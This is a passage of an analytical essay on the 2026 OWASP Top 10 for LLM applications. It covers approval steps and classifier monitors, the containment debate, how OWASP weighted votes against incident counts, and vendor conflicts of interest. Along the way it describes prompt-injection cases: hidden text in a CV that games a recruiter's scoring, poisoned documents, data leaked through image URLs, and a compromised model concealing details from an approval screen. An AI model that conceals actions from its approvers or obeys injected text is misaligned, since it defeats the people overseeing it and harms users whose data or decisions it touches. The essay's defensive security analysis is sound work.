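OWASP recommends approval only for high-risk actions, and these results are a strong argument for that restriction. People seem to pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. When Claude Code presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them, though presumably often because they wanted something different rather than because they had spotted a danger.

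Approval can also fail because a compromised model may hide or change information before the user sees it, as OWASP's 2023 entry mentioned. All the successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition involved concealment, which suggests that this is a realistic concern. An approval screen should therefore show the recipient and message taken directly from the pending action, not the model's description of them.

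Letting a classifier decide avoids fatigue but brings back some of the uncertainty of the first group of measures. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used the results to reduce the share of attacks that the classifier missed from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

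### The dispute over containment

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with OWASP's 2026 advice in principle but expects the industry to misread it. He argued to ReversingLabs that most security professionals, when told to contain the damage, will add another gate, approval step or policy engine in front of the agent. That works for traditional software, which a reviewer can inspect and approve before anyone runs it, but an agent produces new behavior on every run, so nobody can approve that behavior in advance.

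Maccherone would invest in feedback instead. The system should detect a failure quickly, find its exact cause and adapt so that it doesn't recur, much as engineers keep a large website running. The agent needs enough freedom to repair itself this way, so Maccherone is also skeptical of the high ranking for excessive agency. Restricting agents too tightly could leave them less able to find and close their own security holes.

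In the same article, Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and identity software, defends containment because permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not. He wants the agent's credentials to reach only what it strictly needs, expire quickly and be easy to revoke. He considers a fooled agent a minor incident rather than a breach if it can reach only one record instead of a whole database.

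Hayes has the better argument about permissions. A read-only login blocks every attempt to write, so nobody has to predict what an agent will do. Maccherone's objection applies better to approval steps and classifiers, which have to judge each action, and Anthropic's study of human approval supports him there. But feedback can't recall an email that an agent has already sent, and an agent with broad powers to repair itself would be a valuable target for injection.

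Permissions can't prevent the misuse of an allowed action. The recruiter's system must be able to give high scores, so no access rule will catch a candidate who got one with hidden text. Somebody has to notice that the score doesn't match the CV, so Maccherone's emphasis on feedback makes sense for this kind of failure.

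## Is first place justified, and what has the list changed in practice?

Until 2026, the main evidence for putting prompt injection first was that practitioners kept voting for it. For the current edition, OWASP also counted recorded incidents. Contrary to the votes, prompt injection would not have made the top ten on that count alone. OWASP still ranked it first, and whether that was right depends largely on why so few prompt injection incidents were recorded.

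### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project then built classifiers to process the records, and that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort. He said this was the first time the project had enough data to influence its decisions.

The vote still counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry "by a tier" when the vote and the incident record differed greatly.

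Invicti, Respan and ReversingLabs report the weights, but neither they nor OWASP's announcement gives the formula that turned votes and counts into a ranking. The formula matters because the weights alone don't obviously produce the published result.

The table below is an illustration that uses an invented scoring rule. An entry gets ten points for first place, nine for second and so on, and none if it falls outside the top ten.

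| Hypothetical entry | Points from the vote (×0.75) | Points from incidents (×0.25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in the vote, outside the top ten in incidents | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Second in both | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Third in both | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ninth in the vote, first in incidents | 2 | 10 | 4 |

Prompt injection is the first row, and it ranks below the next two. The second row could well be sensitive information disclosure, since Infosecurity Magazine reports that its vote closely matches its incident record. The last row resembles misinformation, which practitioners voted near the bottom although it was near the top of the incident record. That row's four points equal the score of an entry ranked seventh in both, and OWASP placed misinformation seventh. Averaging ranks therefore roughly reproduces OWASP's placement of misinformation, but not its placement of prompt injection.

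OWASP may have used vote totals instead of ranks. If both measures are on the same scale, prompt injection stays ahead of a rival when its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incidents, so a landslide in the vote would be enough. The project leaders could also have adjusted the order by hand after seeing the data. ReversingLabs reports that the balance of weights determined every final rank, which suggests a formula, while Invicti says prompt injection kept its place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for its low incident count. The ranking depends on that explanation being true only if the leaders' judgment, rather than a landslide, kept prompt injection first.

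Prompt injection fell outside the top ten in the incident ranking, so at least ten other categories must have ranked above it. OWASP therefore presumably sorted the incidents into more categories than the final list has. Respan reports that OWASP decided against adding new categories and put attacks hidden in images or audio under prompt injection. If the classifiers counted those attacks separately, they undercounted prompt injection, though the difference may be small.

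### Why are there so few recorded injections?

OWASP explains the low counts by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," which it calls the defense effect. Invicti makes the stronger claim that low counts mean the defenses are working.

This explanation is probably partly right. Prompt injection is the best-known weakness of LLMs, and AI companies do train their models to resist it. But defending hard against a flaw doesn't usually keep it out of vulnerability databases. Web developers have fought SQL injection for more than two decades and have a fix that works, yet it was still near the top of MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, which draws on public vulnerability records. The comparison is rough because there are far more websites than LLM applications. Still, OWASP needs to explain why defense would keep prompt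 injection out of the records so much more effectively than it does other flaws.

The defense effect is also hard to reconcile with what the project's leaders believe about the defenses. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is now considered as unavoidable as death and taxes, and that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. Nasr and colleagues' results also suggest that a determined attacker would usually get through. If so, the low counts need another explanation, perhaps that limits on permissions are preventing the harm or that few determined attackers have tried.

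The second possibility, that few incidents are recorded because few attacks succeed, is the simplest argument against first place. Several of the best-known cases, including EchoLeak and MemoryTrap, were flaws that researchers found and reported. They prove that an attack is possible, but not that criminals often use it. Criminals may still find it easier to steal passwords.

Successful attacks may also go unnoticed, especially when the data leaks through an image URL. A company that does notice can often fix its own chatbot quietly, since vulnerability databases mostly cover products that many organizations use. By contrast, when a lawyer cites a case that a chatbot invented, the error appears in a public court filing.

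If OWASP's classifiers assigned only one category to each incident, they would also have undercounted causes. The 2026 edition includes a diagram, described by Eric, that arranges the ten risks in rings. Attacks enter at the outside, pass through amplifiers such as excessive agency and improper output handling, and end in impacts at the center. People who report an incident usually know the impact but may never learn how the attack began. A classifier could reasonably have filed the Superhuman leak under sensitive information disclosure, for example. IEEE's *Securing the LLM Stack* (2026), a briefing for engineers on the 2025 list, includes a case study in which one poisoned document passes through six of the ten categories.

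Mislabeling seems at least as good an explanation as the defense effect, because it doesn't assume that teams defend themselves well. It is also easier to check, since OWASP could review the 6,639 records and mark every one in which outside text changed a model's behavior, whatever the eventual harm.

Testing the defense effect requires evidence from outside the corpus, which counts only what somebody discovered and published. Companies' logs are the obvious source, since they should contain many blocked attempts if defenses are stopping a large number of attacks, and few if hardly anyone is attacking. Comparing similar applications with strong and weak defenses would also help, because the weakly defended ones should suffer more successful injections if OWASP is right.

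### The case for first place without the defense effect

Prompt injection has a reasonable claim to first place even if the defense effect turns out to be small. One argument is that exposure is widespread and growing. OWASP writes that the risk exists "everywhere a model reads untrusted input, which is to say everywhere." Many developers now connect models to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, and Invicti points out that each new connection gives the model more text to read without a trust boundary. OWASP's 2026 examples include support tickets and feedback forms, ordinary business channels that people didn't use to see as a way to give software instructions.

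Prompt injection also has no general fix. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at a London security conference in June, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. Most of the other entries have some well-understood remedies. For example, a developer can encode output before a browser displays it, or cap how much a user can spend.

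Prompt injection also lets attackers exploit other weaknesses. An assistant with too many permissions might delete the wrong file by accident, but an outsider who can inject instructions can choose which file it deletes. Incident counts don't reflect this because they give every incident equal weight, regardless of how much worse an attacker could make it.

These arguments support considering prompt injection first when designing an application. They don't show that it causes the most harm today, which is how many readers will understand "number one risk," or that a team should spend money on injection defenses first. Eric argues that the diagram gives no standard answer about which entry to fix first, because each team has to start with the impact its system can least tolerate. A hospital's records assistant and a public chatbot with a large computing bill would start with different entries.

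### The misinformation gap

Misinformation has the widest gap between vote and record on the list, in the opposite direction from prompt injection. The 2026 edition defines it as wrong or misleading output credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent. Invicti gives the example of a programming assistant that invents a security flaw and files a critical ticket about it, which an engineer then spends three hours investigating. An agent with access to production systems could act on the same mistake itself.

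Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post from a company that sells code-checking tools, attributes the gap to security people's habit of looking for attackers. That is plausible, since a model can be wrong without being attacked. The post also claims that the record shows these failures are the most expensive, but a count of incidents can't show that, because ten thousand small errors might cost less than one stolen database.

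The voters weren't necessarily mistaken, either. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who runs another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the data measures what has caused harm. The vote may partly reflect how companies divide work. A security engineer asked to rank security risks might put misinformation low because someone else in the company is responsible for accuracy.

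OWASP's vote and its incident record disagree most about prompt injection and misinformation. OWASP concludes that the record understates the danger of prompt injection, which the vote rated higher, but it takes the record as a warning about misinformation, which the vote rated lower. Each interpretation may be correct, and erring toward caution is sensible in a security document. But the incident data will be a weak check on the vote if it can only raise OWASP's estimate of a risk.

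### Who uses the list?

The defense effect depends on teams having changed how they build and protect LLM applications. The list has certainly reached many teams, but some of the evidence usually cited for its influence is weaker than it looks.

An appendix to the 2026 edition maps its ten entries to nine other frameworks, which Invicti lists. They include the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ATLAS, which is MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI systems, and MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The appendix helps a company that already follows one of these frameworks see where prompt injection belongs in it. But OWASP drew up the mappings, so they aren't evidence that NIST or MITRE has adopted the list. Three of the nine frameworks are OWASP's own.

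NIST's website hosts slides by Sotiropoulos, a contributor to OWASP's agentic work, which shows some contact between the organizations, but the slides are mainly about the agentic project. OWASP's clearest claim to have influenced formal standards also concerns a project other than the Top 10. The *AI Exchange*, OWASP's 384-page guide to AI security, says it shaped the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act.

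The list's use in guidance and training is better documented. Google's security documentation for Android developers refers to OWASP in explaining prompt injection, and IEEE, the engineers' professional association, offered its briefing on the list for free.

The list has probably had its greatest practical effect on testing and purchasing. Respan's attack-testing tool labels each confirmed finding with an OWASP identifier, and a company can set it to block software releases that score too badly. A buyer who asks whether a product has passed tests against the OWASP list may therefore get a fairly specific answer.

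Respan warns that some of the list's categories, such as supply chain and data poisoning, can't be tested through conversation with a model, because the tester needs to see how the developer obtained and built the model. It advises testers to report these categories as untested instead of counting them as passes. A supplier that ignores this advice could claim to have tested against the whole list after testing only part of it.

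### Has the list made systems safer?

The downloads and the project's LinkedIn membership show that people want the list, but not what they did after reading it. To judge its practical effect, one would want to know whether teams that adopted the list gave their agents fewer permissions, and whether those agents then did less damage than comparable ones elsewhere.

OWASP has warned about excessive agency since 2023, yet it has risen to third place, and Invicti reports that both the vote and the incident record support the rise. NTTデータ先端技術 observes that the 2026 entry adds little of substance, and concludes that a danger people already expected has now appeared in practice. Apparently not enough developers followed OWASP's advice. However, the number of agents has grown so quickly that incidents could have risen even if each agent had become safer, and there might have been even more incidents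 without the list.

Many Claude Code users skip permission checks, which is another discouraging sign. It suggests that not every team is working hard to defend against prompt injection, though these users may have good reasons, such as working in an isolated environment.

Models have become better at resisting injection, but it is hard to attribute this progress to OWASP. AI companies want to sell agents that can safely read email and browse the web, so they would have had to work on injection anyway. The list has more likely helped by providing a shared vocabulary, which a security team can use to explain to a manager why an assistant shouldn't have a particular permission.

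### Sponsors and critics

The security companies that sponsor the list and help write it also use it in their advertising, and both leaders of the 2026 edition work for such companies. Constantin advises readers to keep Wilson's job at Exabeam in mind. OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI* identifies Wilson's co-leader, Rock Lambros, as director of AI standards and governance at Zenity, which sells software that monitors agents and blocks their actions. In a post for Zenity about the new list, Lambros describes the risk of models that can act and calls Zenity "the platform built to close it."

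OWASP's announcement includes endorsements from sponsors and supporters, among them Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, whose product addresses excessive agency. He says that excessive agency is where expert judgment and the record agree most clearly, and that this "tells enterprises where to start." Respan reports that OWASP has the highest confidence in a different entry, sensitive information disclosure. Bargury may have been speaking loosely, since Invicti makes similar claims about both entries. The announcement also promotes an expanded OWASP directory of AI security products, so readers can find both the risks and products to buy within the same project.

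Sander Schulhoff, a co-author of Nasr and colleagues' study, criticized the industry more broadly in a December 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast. He argued that guardrails, the filters that companies sell to screen a model's inputs and outputs, don't stop determined attackers. He was also skeptical of automated attack testing as a product, because every current model can be fooled and so the test will always find something. He wasn't criticizing OWASP in particular, but companies that sell protection benefit when the top-ranked risk is one nobody can eliminate, because their customers always have a reason to buy more.

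OWASP's current advice suits some vendors better than others. It tells developers to assume that the model will be fooled, which is bad publicity for filters that promise to prevent this and much better for companies that sell control over what agents do, such as Zenity. This doesn't show that anyone distorted the ranking, and much of the advice, such as using a read-only login, costs little and requires no new product.

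The project answers such criticism by pointing out that anyone can contribute and that, since 2026, it has checked its vote against data. According to IEEE's briefing, the list has more than 600 contributors in 18 countries, which makes it hard for one company to control the result. Contributors could still share a bias, because people whose employers sell AI security can more easily spend working hours on the list. The check against data is a better answer, although the project's leaders also decided how much weight to give it and supplied the explanation for its most awkward result. A breakdown of the vote by employer would help. If practitioners who don't sell defenses also ranked prompt injection first, commercial interest would be a much less likely explanation for its position.
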